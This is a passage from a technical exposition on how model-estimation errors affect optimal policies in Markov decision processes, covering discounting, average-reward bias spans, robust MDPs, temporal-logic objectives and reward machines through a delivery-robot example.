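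Later work mostly refines the conditions under which a shorter horizon helps. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, study temporal-difference learning, which estimates values from observed transitions without building a model. They prove that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to penalising large value estimates, after adjusting the reward scale and the learning rate. In their experiments, this helped most when data were scarce, spread evenly over the states, and came from a process that moves slowly between regions. *POMRL* (2022) reports that good prior knowledge of the transitions allows a longer horizon, as does more data. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent sees only part of the state. A shorter horizon has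 no advantage when the model is accurate. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, relate the loss from a short horizon to the structure of the MDP.

These results concern average performance over many problems, and none of them makes up for a hazard missing from the data. In the delivery robot's estimated model, the stairwell is unreachable, so the short route is better than the long one and the planner sends the robot past the stairs at every discount factor γ below 1.

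## When long-run average rewards are stable and when they are not

Consider an agent in a state that pays a reward of 1 at every step and has no exit. A second state, also without an exit, pays 0. The agent's long-run average, or gain, is 1. Now suppose an estimated model gets this slightly wrong. In the estimate, the agent slips from the paying state into the other one with probability δ₁ per step, and slips back with probability δ₂. It then moves between the two states forever. In the long run it makes as many moves one way as the other, so the fraction of time it spends in the paying state, which is also its average reward, is

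δ₂ / (δ₁ + δ₂).

The average depends only on the ratio of the two errors, as with the robot that could drift into either the charging room or the stairwell. If the errors are equal, the average is 0.5, however small they are. Changing the ratio can give any average from 0 to 1.

With a single policy, the error affects only the predicted reward. But suppose the agent first chooses between the state with reward 1 and a third state that gives 0.6 at every step forever. The true long-run averages for these choices are 1 and 0.6, but an estimate with δ₁ = δ₂ gives 0.5 and 0.6. The planner therefore chooses the third state and loses 0.4 per step, however small the errors are.

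Under discounting the same errors are harmless. On the scale from 0 to 1, the discounted value of starting in the paying state is

(1 − γ + γδ₂) / (1 − γ + γ(δ₁ + δ₂)).

When both errors are one in a million, the discounted value is 0.9999 at γ = 0.99, about 0.67 at γ = 0.999999, and close to 0.5 when γ is much closer to 1. The value tends to 1 if the errors shrink to 0 with γ fixed, but to 0.5 if γ tends to 1 with the errors fixed. The limit average corresponds to taking γ to 1 first, so even very small errors bring it down to 0.5.

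### How the bias span limits the damage

Many long-run averages are nevertheless stable, because the agent loses only a limited amount of reward before it recovers from a wrong transition.

The bias measures this loss. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) defines the bias of a policy in a state as the total reward the policy collects from there in excess of its gain. For example, suppose an agent moves between two states, one with reward 1 per step and the other with reward 0. At each step, it leaves the first state with probability p and returns from the second with probability q. Its gain is q/(p+q), and starting in the first state rather than the second earns it 1/(p+q) more total reward. This difference in bias between the best and worst states is called the bias span.

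If the best achievable gain g is the same from every state, then g and the optimal bias b satisfy an average-reward version of the Bellman equation:

g + b(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s′) ].

An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy. The gain is then the same from every state, because the agent can leave a bad starting state and do as well as it would have from any other.

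Let P′ be a second set of transition probabilities whose L1 distance from P is at most ε for every state and action. Replacing P with P′ changes the sum in the equation by at most half of ε times the bias span. The reason is the same as in the simulation lemma: the errors add up to zero, so we can measure b from the midpoint of its range. For every action, this gives

R(s, a) ≤ g + ½ε × span + [ b(s) − Σ P′(s, a, s′) b(s′) ].

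The last bracket is the expected drop in b over one step. Over T steps, these drops add up to the expected difference between the first and last values of b. Those values differ by at most the span, so the average drop goes to zero as T grows. So no policy has a gain above g + ½ε × span in the second model. A policy that uses only actions attaining the maximum in the Bellman equation has a gain of at least g − ½ε × span there, by the same calculation in the other direction. The best gains of the two models therefore differ by at most half the bias span times ε.

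Boone's Lemma B.19 is a bound of this form, with the smaller of the two models' bias spans and an added term for errors in the rewards. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) uses a similar bound for the gain of a fixed policy (Lemma 32), with the diameter D of the MDP in place of the span. The diameter is the longest expected time to get from one state to another when the agent uses the quickest policy for that trip. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal bias span is at most D, because an agent in a poor state can always travel to a better one and lose at most 1 per step on the way. A bad policy can have a span much larger than D. Boone and Gaujal's policies avoid this only because their planner picks policies that are optimal in one of the two models.

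The two-state chain illustrates the bound. In both rows of the table, an error adds 0.001 to the probability p of leaving the rewarding state, an L1 change of 0.002.

| p and q | Gain | Bias span | Gain after the change | Actual change | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.909 | 9.1 | 0.901 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ | 0.909 | 9,091 | 0.090 | 0.819 | 0.901 |

The two chains have the same gain and suffer the same error, but the slow one loses nine-tenths of its average. Once it has left the paying state it needs 10,000 steps on average to get back, so leaving more often is expensive. (The bound in the second row uses the span after the change, about 901. With the original span it would be 9.1, which is useless for an average between 0 and 1.)

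The bound also explains the example of two states without exits. If both errors are δ, the estimate has a bias span of 1/(2δ) and its L1 distance from the true model is 2δ. Half the product of these is ½, which equals the difference between the two models' average rewards. Making δ smaller doesn't reduce the bound, because the span grows in proportion to 1/δ.

### When a fallen robot can be rescued

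The delivery robot from the first section does not meet the condition the bound requires. Its highest long-run average reward is 0.33 if it starts in the corridor and 0 if it starts in the stairwell, because it cannot leave the stairwell.

Suppose instead that staff carry a fallen robot back to the corridor after R steps on average. Each attempt at the short route then takes 1.9 + 0.02R steps on average, including time at the hatch and in the stairwell, and earns 0.9. The long route still earns 0.333 per step. In the estimate from 100 trials without a fall, the short route earns 0.476 per step, so the planner picks it whatever R is.

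If R is 20, the short route earns 0.391. The planner's forecast is too high by 0.085, but its choice is right. If R is 1,000, the short route earns 0.041, and the planner's choice reduces the robot's reward by 0.29 per step. The break-even point is R = 40. The estimate and its error are the same in all these cases, and only the recovery time changes. So an owner who wants a reliable average can either measure the transition probabilities more accurately or make recovery faster. Faster recovery doesn't help with the formula "never enter the stairwell", because a single fall violates it even if the rescue takes one step.

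### The right best average and the wrong policy

The bound answers only the second of the three questions in the first section, so a policy that is optimal in the estimated model may still do badly in the true model.

A robot at a charging dock can wait there and earn 0, or go to a ward, where it can earn 1 for every step it stays. It can return to the dock at any time. The robot can get from either place to the other, so the MDP is communicating. Its best gain is 1 from both places, and its bias span is 1 because the robot loses one step's reward by starting at the dock instead of the ward. Judged by its bias span, the MDP is very stable.

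Suppose that in the estimate, a robot waiting at the dock drifts into the ward with a small probability δ per step. The best gain is still 1. A robot that always waits at the dock, and stays in the ward once it gets there, now reaches the ward with probability 1. Its gain in the estimate is also 1, because the zeros it earned at the dock don't affect the long-run average. "Always wait" is therefore gain-optimal in the estimate for every positive δ, but it earns 0 forever in the true model. The specification isn't robust here, even though the optimal value is constant in δ and so continuous.

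This failure can occur even when every move is reversible, as in this example. The "eventually" example in the second section failed in the same way, but the agent there had no way back.

A related problem arises in Boone and Gaujal's learning algorithm, which plans with a set of plausible models. Some of these models contain transitions that don't exist in reality, so a policy can look good because of states it will never reach. For their guarantee, they assume, roughly, that the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible. They conjecture that removing this assumption would require significantly reworking the planning routine.

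### Using the bias to choose

The estimate is enough to tell that going is better. A robot that goes loses one step's reward before it starts to earn, while a robot that waits loses 1/δ steps' reward on average, or 1,000 steps' reward if δ is 0.001. Neither loss affects the gain, because both are finite, but both affect the bias. Boone calls a policy bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among gain-optimal policies. In the estimate, going is bias-optimal and waiting isn't.

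This remedy works in general, as the proof above already shows. A bias-optimal policy uses only actions that attain the maximum in the Bellman equation. Apply the two inequalities with the estimate as the first model and the true environment as the second. The policy's true gain is at least g − ½ε × span, and no policy's true gain exceeds g + ½ε × span. So the bias-optimal policy of the estimate loses at most

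ε × span

in the true model, where the span is that of the estimate, which the planner can compute. The argument requires the best gain to be the same from every state in the estimate, but makes no such demand on the true model.

In the discounted case, the loss on the same scale was at most γε/(1−γ). Here the bias span takes the place of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). A span of 9.1 requires about as much accuracy as a discount factor of 0.89, and a span of 9,091 about as much as 0.9999. Unlike the effective horizon, which the designer chooses, the bias span is determined by the environment.

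If the true model is communicating, the span of the estimate stays bounded as the estimate approaches the truth, unlike in the example of the two states without exits. If the true model has diameter D and the estimate is within L1 distance 1/D of it, then an agent in the estimate that follows the true model's quickest policy to a destination still makes at least half the expected progress at each step. The diameter of the estimate is therefore at most 2D, and the loss is at most 2Dε. So choosing by bias makes average reward robust on communicating MDPs.

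A planner that stops at a nearly optimal policy can't rule out "always wait" by checking that a policy's gain is within some η of the best, because "always wait" has exactly the optimal gain in the estimate. The planner has to check the Bellman equation in every state instead. At the dock, the waiting robot falls short of the equation by 1 − δ, almost a full reward per step. A policy that falls short by at most η in every state loses at most ε × span + η.

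Planning with a discount factor close to 1 has much the same effect as choosing by bias. For γ near 1, the discounted value of a policy is approximately g/(1−γ) + b, so when two policies have the same gain g, the one with the higher bias b has the higher discounted value. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1 and going is worth 0.99.

### When every policy is stable

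The tie-break is unnecessary under a stronger condition, that the MDP is unichain. This means that under every policy that depends only on the current state, the agent ends up circulating forever in the same set of states, wherever it starts. Its long-run average reward under any such policy therefore doesn't depend on the starting state.

Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, uses this condition to show that an optimal policy loses only an amount proportional to ε when the model changes by ε. The theorem concerns a special class of MDPs, but this step of the argument doesn't depend on the class. For one policy, the long-run fractions of time in each state change smoothly with the transition probabilities, so its gain changes by at most some constant times ε. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick a fixed action in each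 state, and the largest of their constants works for all of them. By the argument in the first section, the policy that was optimal before the change then loses at most twice that constant times ε. (Kantawala also assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state.)

However, the constant depends on the MDP and can be very large. In the slow two-state chain, it is in the thousands. The theorem also holds only for errors below an unquantified threshold.

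The unichain condition is also more restrictive than it sounds. Any robot that can stand still in two different places violates it, because under a policy of staying put in both, the robot could end up in either one. The robot at the dock is one example, since it can wait at the dock or stay in the ward. Being able to stop anywhere is a common safety feature, but this theorem doesn't cover robots that have it.

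### Planning for the worst average

So far the planner has trusted a single estimate. The robust MDPs mentioned in the first section instead give each state and action a set of possible transition distributions, and a policy's value is its lowest average over all the resulting models. (Others have applied the same idea to LTL objectives.)

For the robot at the dock, the set might include every model in which a waiting robot drifts into the ward with a probability between 0 and δ. The worst case for waiting is 0 and the worst case for going is 1, so the planner goes. Worst-case planning helps much less for the two states without exits. If each slip has a probability between 0 and δ, the worst model has slips out of the state with reward 1 and none back, so the worst-case average is 0 for every positive δ. A planner that can choose a third state with reward 0.1 takes it and gives up 0.9. That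 choice is correct for someone who can't rule out the slips, but the worst-case average for the original two states still jumps from 0 to 1 when δ reaches 0.

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) uses discounting to compute worst-case average rewards. In a single model, (1−γ) times the discounted value of a policy tends to the policy's gain as γ tends to 1. The paper examines whether the same limit holds for the worst case over a set of models, since it might fail if the worst model changes with γ.

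For example, suppose the waiting robot's owner knows that the drift probability is positive but has no lower limit for it. Then the long-run average of waiting is 1 in every model in the set. Yet for any fixed γ, a small enough drift probability makes the discounted value of waiting as close to 0 as you like. Taking the worst case over the models and then the limit as γ approaches 1 gives 0, while taking the limit first gives 1.

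Wang and his co-authors exclude such cases by assuming that the sets are closed and that every policy is unichain in every model. Closing the set in the example adds a drift probability of 0, which breaks the unichain assumption. Under these assumptions the convergence is uniform, meaning that one γ is close enough to 1 for all policies and models. The authors remark that their proof needs only a uniform bound on the matrices that turn rewards into biases, so the result again relies on a bounded bias.

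It follows that for large enough γ, every optimal policy of the discounted worst-case problem is also optimal for the worst-case average. Their first algorithm repeatedly applies the discounted worst-case Bellman update while raising γ at a controlled rate. A second algorithm does without discounting and solves the worst-case version of the average-reward Bellman equation,

g + h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + min over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) h(s′) ],

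by a form of value iteration. The average-reward update doesn't shrink errors at every step as the discounted one does, and so convergence takes more work to prove.

### A game against the model

*Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2023) drops the unichain assumption. It instead requires each set of distributions to be a polytope, meaning all mixtures of a finite list of corner distributions. Sets defined by an interval for each probability, or by a maximum L1 distance, are polytopes.

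They turn the robust MDP into a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent then picks a corner of the polytope of possible transition distributions for that state and action. The next state is drawn from the distribution at that corner. The opponent can produce any other distribution in the polytope by choosing among the corners at random. The opponent's moves earn no reward, so they double the agent's rewards to keep the average reward per move the same.

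In such turn-based games, both players have optimal strategies that always make the same choice in the same position. The agent therefore has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The opponent can minimize the average reward with one fixed choice of corners, so it gains nothing from changing the model during the run. Deciding whether the worst-case average reaches a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, because a policy can serve as a short certificate that it does and a model as a short certificate that it doesn't.

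The size of the game grows with the number of corners, which depends on how the designer describes the error. For an action with 20 possible next states, none with a probability close to 0, a limit on the L1 distance gives 20 × 19 = 380 corners. A separate limit of ±δ on each probability, as in the definition of δ-close models, gives 184,756.

Chatterjee and his co-authors solve the game by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In their experiments, this was much faster than the value iteration of Wang and colleagues on unichain problems, and it also worked on problems without that structure. For example, it can compute the worst-case average for two states without exits, although that average is still discontinuous.

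### How much data the worst case needs

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study how many samples a learner needs from a simulator when its performance will be judged in the worst environment near that simulator. An environment is near if each of its transition distributions differs from the simulator's by at most σ in total variation distance, or equivalently 2σ in L1 distance. The margin σ accounts for a gap between the simulator and reality, which no amount of simulator data can reveal, rather than for sampling error.

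The analysis assumes that every policy is unichain in every model in the set. It uses two bias spans, H₀ in the simulator and H_σ in the worst-case Bellman equation, and counts any span below 1 as 1. Neither span bounds the other, and there are problems with any combination of the two.

Some policy that is optimal in the simulator loses at most σH₀ in the worst case. This is the bias-span bound again, since half of 2σ times H₀ is σH₀. If the learner can tolerate a loss ε well above σH₀, it can ignore the margin and simply plan for the simulator. The number of samples required for each action in each state is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

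min(H₀, H_σ) / ε².

If ε is well below σH₀, the requirement rises to

( min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ² ) / ε².

They prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates, apart from the same factors. The sample counts in earlier guarantees grew with the square of a span at least as large as H_σ. With H₀ = 10, H_σ = 50, σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the new formula gives 350,000 samples per action and the older one gives at least 25 million.

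Their algorithms are "plug-in" methods. They estimate the simulator's probabilities from counts, then solve a discounted problem as if the estimates were exact. If the learner knows both spans, it can compute γ from them. In the numerical example, it would solve the worst-case problem with 1−γ = ε/(3H_σ), an effective horizon of 15,000 steps. If it doesn't know the spans, it tries γ = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. For each γ, it computes one policy for the estimated simulator and one for the worst case. It then computes a lower confidence bound on each policy's worst-case average and returns the policy with the highest bound. This needs hardly more data than when the spans are known. It also gives the owner a guarantee in terms of quantities she has, which the definition of robustness did not. She still has to supply σ and vouch for the unichain assumption.

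### Errors that go together

The methods above all let the opponent choose the worst distribution for each state and action separately. Sets of models that allow this are called rectangular, and they can be too pessimistic. For example, if nobody knows how slippery the hospital's floors are, the same unknown affects every corridor, but a rectangular set also contains models in which the floors are slippery only where the robot needs grip.

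Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, allow sets of models of any shape, as when patients' transitions between states of health depend on shared genetic and demographic factors. The opponent picks one model at the start and keeps it, while the agent may use everything it has observed, so the problem becomes one of learning. A policy's regret after T steps is the total reward it has lost compared with earning the model's best average throughout. If regret grows more slowly than T, uniformly over the set, the loss per step tends to zero whichever model the opponent picked. No policy can do better, so this one is optimal for the worst case. The best worst-case average is then the lowest of the models' best averages, just as if the agent had known the model from the start.

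Policies of this kind don't always exist. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that close behind it, with a reward of 1 per step behind one and 0 behind the other, and two models differ in which door leads to the reward. The best average is 1 in both models, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.5, because the agent learns which door is right only after going through. Wang and Si therefore assume that every model is weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can travel between all states except for some that it leaves for good under every policy. Known learning algorithms then have low enough regret to serve as such policies. A stairwell without an exit violates this assumption, and a robot can't safely test whether dashing past it is fatal.

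Even where the assumption holds, a policy that is optimal in the long run can do very poorly over any finite time. A learning algorithm keeps exploring, so its total shortfall typically grows without limit, for instance in proportion to √T over T steps. Wang and Si construct a policy that avoids this. It follows the best policy for the worst model in the set while testing statistically whether the observed transitions fit that model. If the test rejects the model, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current period, then starts again with a longer period and a stricter standard for rejection. The policy's expected total shortfall relative to the best worst-case average stays below a constant of the order of the bias span at all times.

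## Errors that leave the set of possible transitions unchanged

The failures that persist at every level of accuracy occur only when an error creates or removes a transition. In the examples so far, the estimate gave a waiting robot a small chance of falling, or of drifting into the ward, when neither could happen. If the estimate instead has the right support, meaning that the same transitions have non-zero probability in both models, a small enough error has little effect, even on an "always" formula or a long-run average. However, the accuracy this requires can be too high to achieve.

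### Why the values become continuous

The state of an MDP doesn't always show whether a formula can still hold. When the delivery robot is in the corridor, it may have already satisfied the formula *tray locked until at the hatch* by visiting the hatch earlier, it may have violated the formula by unlocking the tray too soon, or the formula may still be undecided. An automaton with one state for each case, updated after every step, records which case applies. The product of the MDP and the automaton is an MDP whose states are pairs, such as (corridor, undecided). Its transition probabilities are those of the original MDP, so errors in the model carry over unchanged.

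For a safety formula, the automaton only has to recognise the finite runs that already violate it. Formulas about what happens infinitely often need a parity automaton, in which each state has a number. A run satisfies the formula if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For *always eventually at the hatch*, the number is 0 when the robot is at the hatch and 1 otherwise.

Let W be the set of product states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, recall the older results that the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula equals the best probability of reaching W, and that W depends only on which transitions are possible. The second result holds because an agent that keeps trying an action will see each of its possible outcomes infinitely often,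 whether an outcome has probability 0.9 or 0.001.

Now fix a policy that depends only on the product state. Call a state open if it lies outside W but the policy can still lead from there into W. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities between open states, and let b list the probability of stepping from each open state straight into W. The probabilities x of ever reaching W satisfy x = b + Qx, so

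x = (I − Q)⁻¹ b.

The inverse exists because every open state has a path into W, so the process can't stay among the open states forever. Each entry of the inverse is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities. A fixed support keeps the same states open, so each entry varies continuously with those probabilities.

In one faulty estimate from the second section, a waiting robot drifts into the charging room with small probability a and into the stairwell with small probability c. The corridor is the only open state, so Q is the single number 1 − a − c and the formula gives a/(a + c), which produced the values 0.5 and 0.9. If a and c are both 0, then I − Q is 0 and has no inverse. The corridor then belongs to W instead of the open states, because the robot can stay there safely forever.

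There are finitely many policies that pick a fixed action in each product state, and one of them is always optimal. A small error changes each policy's value only slightly, so the best value also changes only slightly. By the argument in the first section, a policy of this kind that is optimal in the estimated model is therefore nearly optimal in the true model. Chatterjee (2011) proves this with explicit bounds in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* and extends it to games where an opponent takes turns with the agent.

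The restriction to policies that depend only on the product state is necessary. Suppose the robot can toss a coin while it waits, and its policy is to set off for the hatch once tails outnumber heads by 10,000. If the coin is fair in the model, this eventually happens with probability 1, so the policy is optimal there for *eventually at the hatch*. If heads in fact come up with probability 0.501, the chance that the robot ever leaves is about 10⁻¹⁷. However small the error, a large enough required lead has the same effect. So even when the set of possible transitions is unchanged, the formula doesn't meet the strict definition of robustness, which covers every optimal policy. This matters little in practice, because standard planners return policies that satisfy the restriction.

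Long-run averages behave the same way. Solan (2000) proves in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* that the undiscounted value of a two-player game is continuous in the relative interior of the set of transition functions, away from the boundary where some probability reaches 0.

### A task that takes two million steps

Values can change continuously and still change very steeply. Suppose a ward door opens only after the robot passes 20 identity checks in a row. It passes each check with probability 1/2, and a failure sends it back to the first. To pass k checks in a row, the robot must first pass k − 1 and then one more, which it fails half the time. The expected number of checks therefore satisfies E(k) = 2E(k−1) + 2, which gives E(k) = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2, or about 2.1 million when k = 20.

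Suppose the robot also has a small probability h of breaking down permanently at every check. Its chance of ever getting through the door is then very nearly 1/(1 + 2ᵏ⁺¹h).

| Checks in a row | Expected number of checks without breakdowns | Success at h = 10⁻⁷ | Success at h = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| 15 | 65,534 | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 0.83 | 0.32 |
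| 25 | 67 million | 0.13 | 0.015 |

With 20 checks, an error of less than one in a million in h changes the chance of success by half, although both models have the same support. This error can also change the decision. If a porter could make the delivery instead with a 0.6 probability of success, a planner whose model has h = 10⁻⁷ would still send the robot. If the true value is 10⁻⁶, sending the robot makes the probability of success 0.28 lower than sending the porter.

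An error in the probability of passing a check has a similar effect. If that probability is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the robot needs 15.7 million checks on average, and its chance of success at h = 10⁻⁷ drops from 0.83 to 0.39. The robot must pass 20 checks in a row, so the 10% reduction compounds.

On the other hand, a model that leaves out the breakdowns gives a success probability of 1. If the true h is one in a billion, this is wrong by only 0.002, even though the model has the wrong support. The error is small because the task ends with probability 1 either way, so a new transition with a tiny probability has only a limited time in which to occur. The large errors in the earlier sections arise when the new transition leads out of a set of states where the process would otherwise have stayed forever. A fixed support rules them out, but so would the weaker guarantee that those sets stay the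 same.

### Bounds from the length of a run

The time until the outcome is settled gives one general bound. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for safety formulas, as a step towards a shield that works with an uncertain model. Let N be the number of MDP states times the number of automaton states, and let p_min be the smallest non-zero transition probability in any of the models under consideration. All the models have the same support, and each transition distribution is within total variation distance η of the true one. Then the probability that a policy satisfies the formula is lower in the other models than in the true one by at most

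η × N / p_minᴺ.

The lemma covers policies that pick a fixed action in each product state, and policies that choose one of these at random at the start of a run.

The proof pairs runs of one policy in two models, as in the finite-horizon argument in the second section, so that the paired runs diverge with probability at most η at each step. From any state where the outcome is unsettled, some path of at most N steps leads either to a violation or to a set of states where a violation is no longer possible. The process follows that path with probability at least p_minᴺ, so each block of N steps settles the outcome with at least that probability, and the expected time until it is settled is at most N/p_minᴺ. A divergence can affect whether the formula holds only if it happens before then.

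Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this limit on the time conservative, and it usually is. For the delivery robot on the short route, only three product states are reachable and p_min is 0.02, so the limit is 375,000 steps, but the robot falls after 95 steps on average. An owner can get a much tighter bound by calculating the expected time in her own model, which is the sum of a row of (I − Q)⁻¹, with Q now covering all the unsettled states. In the 20-check task with h = 10⁻⁶, the robot finishes or breaks down after about 677,000 checks on average. Multiplying this by the error of 9 × 10⁻⁷ gives a bound of 0.61, close to the actual change of 0.50.

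### Relative errors

A bound on the relative errors in a and c constrains the waiting robot's value, a/(a + c), but a bound on their absolute errors does not. If the estimates of a and c are equal and each is accurate to within 10%, the true value lies between 0.45 and 0.55, however small a and c are.

Chatterjee derives a general bound of this kind from a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell for the entries of x. The formula uses every way of choosing one outgoing transition from each open state without forming a cycle. Each such choice contributes the product of its transition probabilities. The denominator of an entry is the sum of these products over all the choices, and the numerator is the sum over only those whose path from the starting state ends in W. For the waiting robot, the two possible choices have probabilities a and c, which again gives a/(a + c).

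Suppose every transition probability is right to within a factor of 1 + ρ, and the product has n states. Each product of probabilities has at most n factors, so it is right to within (1 + ρ)ⁿ. So are the sums, because they contain no minus signs. Their ratio is right to within (1 + ρ)²ⁿ, and since x is at most 1, its error is at most

(1 + ρ)²ⁿ − 1,

or about 2nρ when ρ is small. This bound doesn't contain p_min. Chatterjee proves the same bound for discounted rewards between 0 and 1, on the scale from 0 to 1, whatever the discount factor. The simulation lemma's bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but this one stays the same, so it also applies to the limit average. In the slow two-state chain of the previous section, an error of 0.001 wiped out nine-tenths of the average reward because it multiplied a probability of 10⁻⁵ by 101. A relative error of 10% in both probabilities would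 have lowered the average only from 0.909 to 0.892.

The effect of a small error can indeed grow with n. Chatterjee gives the example of a walk along a line of 2m + 1 states that starts in the middle and stops at either end. If each step goes left with probability ½ + ε instead of ½, the chance of ending at the left end rises from ½ to about ½ + mε, which is 0.55 for 101 states and ε = 0.001.

An absolute error δ translates into a relative error of at most δ/(p_min − δ), where p_min now refers to either one of the two models. (The main text of Chatterjee's paper has δ/p_min. That is too small when a probability shrinks: a drop from 0.002 to 0.001 halves it, which is a relative error of 1 and not 0.5. The appendix uses the corrected denominator, and for small errors the two agree.) The accuracy needed to keep the change in a policy's value below 0.01 is then roughly as follows, counting only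 reachable product states:

| | Delivery robot | 20 checks, h = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| States | 3 | 22 |
| p_min | 0.02 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Allowed error by N/p_minᴺ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |
| Allowed error by Chatterjee's bound | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

So for a fixed support, the required accuracy need not shrink exponentially with the number of states. A task can take exponentially long, as the checks do, but then only a very small hazard leaves the outcome in doubt, and that hazard already counts in p_min. Chatterjee also gives an accuracy at which a policy that is optimal in the estimate loses at most ε in the true model:

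δ ≤ (p_min/2) × ((1 + ε/2)^(1/2n) − 1).

Here p_min is the smallest non-zero probability in the estimate. The owner can look up this value, but not whether the estimate has the right support.

Estimating the probability of a rare event with good relative accuracy also takes many samples. To estimate a breakdown probability of 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of 10%, the owner has to observe about 100 breakdowns, which takes a billion checks.

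### When the support is known

Chatterjee argues that a known support is often realistic. A designer usually knows which variables an action can change and has to estimate only how often each change happens. One example is a robot that has a correct map and can slip only into a neighbouring square. Another is a communication protocol in which the network either delivers a message or loses it.

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) turns this into a formal condition on sets of models, the Constant-Support Assumption, under which the possible successors of each action are known and only their probabilities are uncertain. For sets that satisfy it, the paper's algorithm for long-run average reward can bound its error without building the full game described in the previous section. The sets must also be closed, and together the two conditions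 imply a positive lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. An owner's estimate that a fall has a probability "between 1% and 3%" meets both conditions, but "at most 3%" does not because it includes zero.

Rare faults are hard to rule out because a transition that never appears in the data may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a probability from counts. After 100 trials without a fall, the 95% interval for the short route runs from 0 to 3.6%. After a million, the upper limit is still about 4 in a million. The usual solution is to assume a value for p_min, which lets a learner eventually conclude that it has seen every outcome. In the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the version that had to learn the set of possible transitions this way needed a minimum number of samples for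 every action before it could start.

A cautious engineer might list every transition that seems conceivable and give the unseen ones a small probability, commonly by adding one imaginary observation of each listed outcome to the counts. Suppose she does this for the robot that can wait in the corridor or dash past the stairwell. She lists staying put and falling as the outcomes of waiting, and falling and arriving as the outcomes of dashing. After 1,000 accurate trials of each action, the robot has never fallen while waiting and never survived a dash. With the imaginary observations, the estimate gives a fall while waiting and a successful dash a probability of 1/1,002 each. This adds two transitions that don't exist, and the result is almost exactly the estimate from the second section in which dashing immediately is the only optimal policy. Changing the two probabilities wouldn't help,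 because dashing immediately is the only optimal policy whenever both are positive.

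## Translating a logical rule into rewards

Because discounted rewards are robust to model error and logical rules aren't, a designer might state a rule in logic and then translate it into discounted rewards for the planner. Littman and colleagues give a small example in which the obvious translation of "avoid the bad states", a penalty for every step in a bad state, fails whatever the size of the penalty.

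### A penalty that stops working

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state on the way, and it chooses once between two routes. The first route passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. With probability 1 − p, the second route reaches the goal just as fast without passing through a bad state. With probability p, it leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave. The first route always breaks the rule, so the second is better for every p below 1.

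Now let the goal pay 1, let each step in a bad state cost r, and let γ be 0.8. The agent reaches the intermediate state at step 1 and the goal at step 2, so the two routes are worth

first route: 0.64 − 0.8r

second route: 0.64(1 − p) − pr(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr.

The second route is worth more when 0.8r − 4pr is greater than 0.64p, or, after dividing by 0.8, when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

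At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. The threshold rises to 0.48 at p = 0.15 and 3.04 at p = 0.19. From p = 0.2 on, the left side of the inequality is zero or negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. At p = 0.3, the inequality holds only if r is below −0.48, which means rewarding the agent for being in a bad state. Littman and colleagues say this is bound to cause other problems.

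The penalty fails because it applies to every visit, while the rule depends only on whether any visit occurs. At γ = 0.8, being stuck in a bad state forever incurs the same total penalty as five visits at the time of the first. A one-in-five chance of getting stuck therefore has the same expected penalty as one certain visit. Raising γ makes this worse, because no penalty works once p, the probability of getting stuck, reaches 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.01. A designer who knew p could choose a γ below 1 − p, but p is one of the probabilities that she doesn't know.

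This failure occurs because the reward encodes a different objective from the rule. The planner uses the exact value of p and maximises the reward correctly, so model error does not contribute.

### Rewards with a memory

Whether the agent has satisfied the rule depends on whether it has been in a bad state before. A reward attached to a single transition can't depend on this history, but the reward from a reward machine can. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, including an initial state, and two functions. The first gives the next internal state from the current one and the state that the MDP has just entered. The second gives the reward for each transition of the MDP, which may depend on the internal state. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one internal state.

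To plan with a reward machine, a planner works in its product with the MDP, where the rewards are ordinary again.

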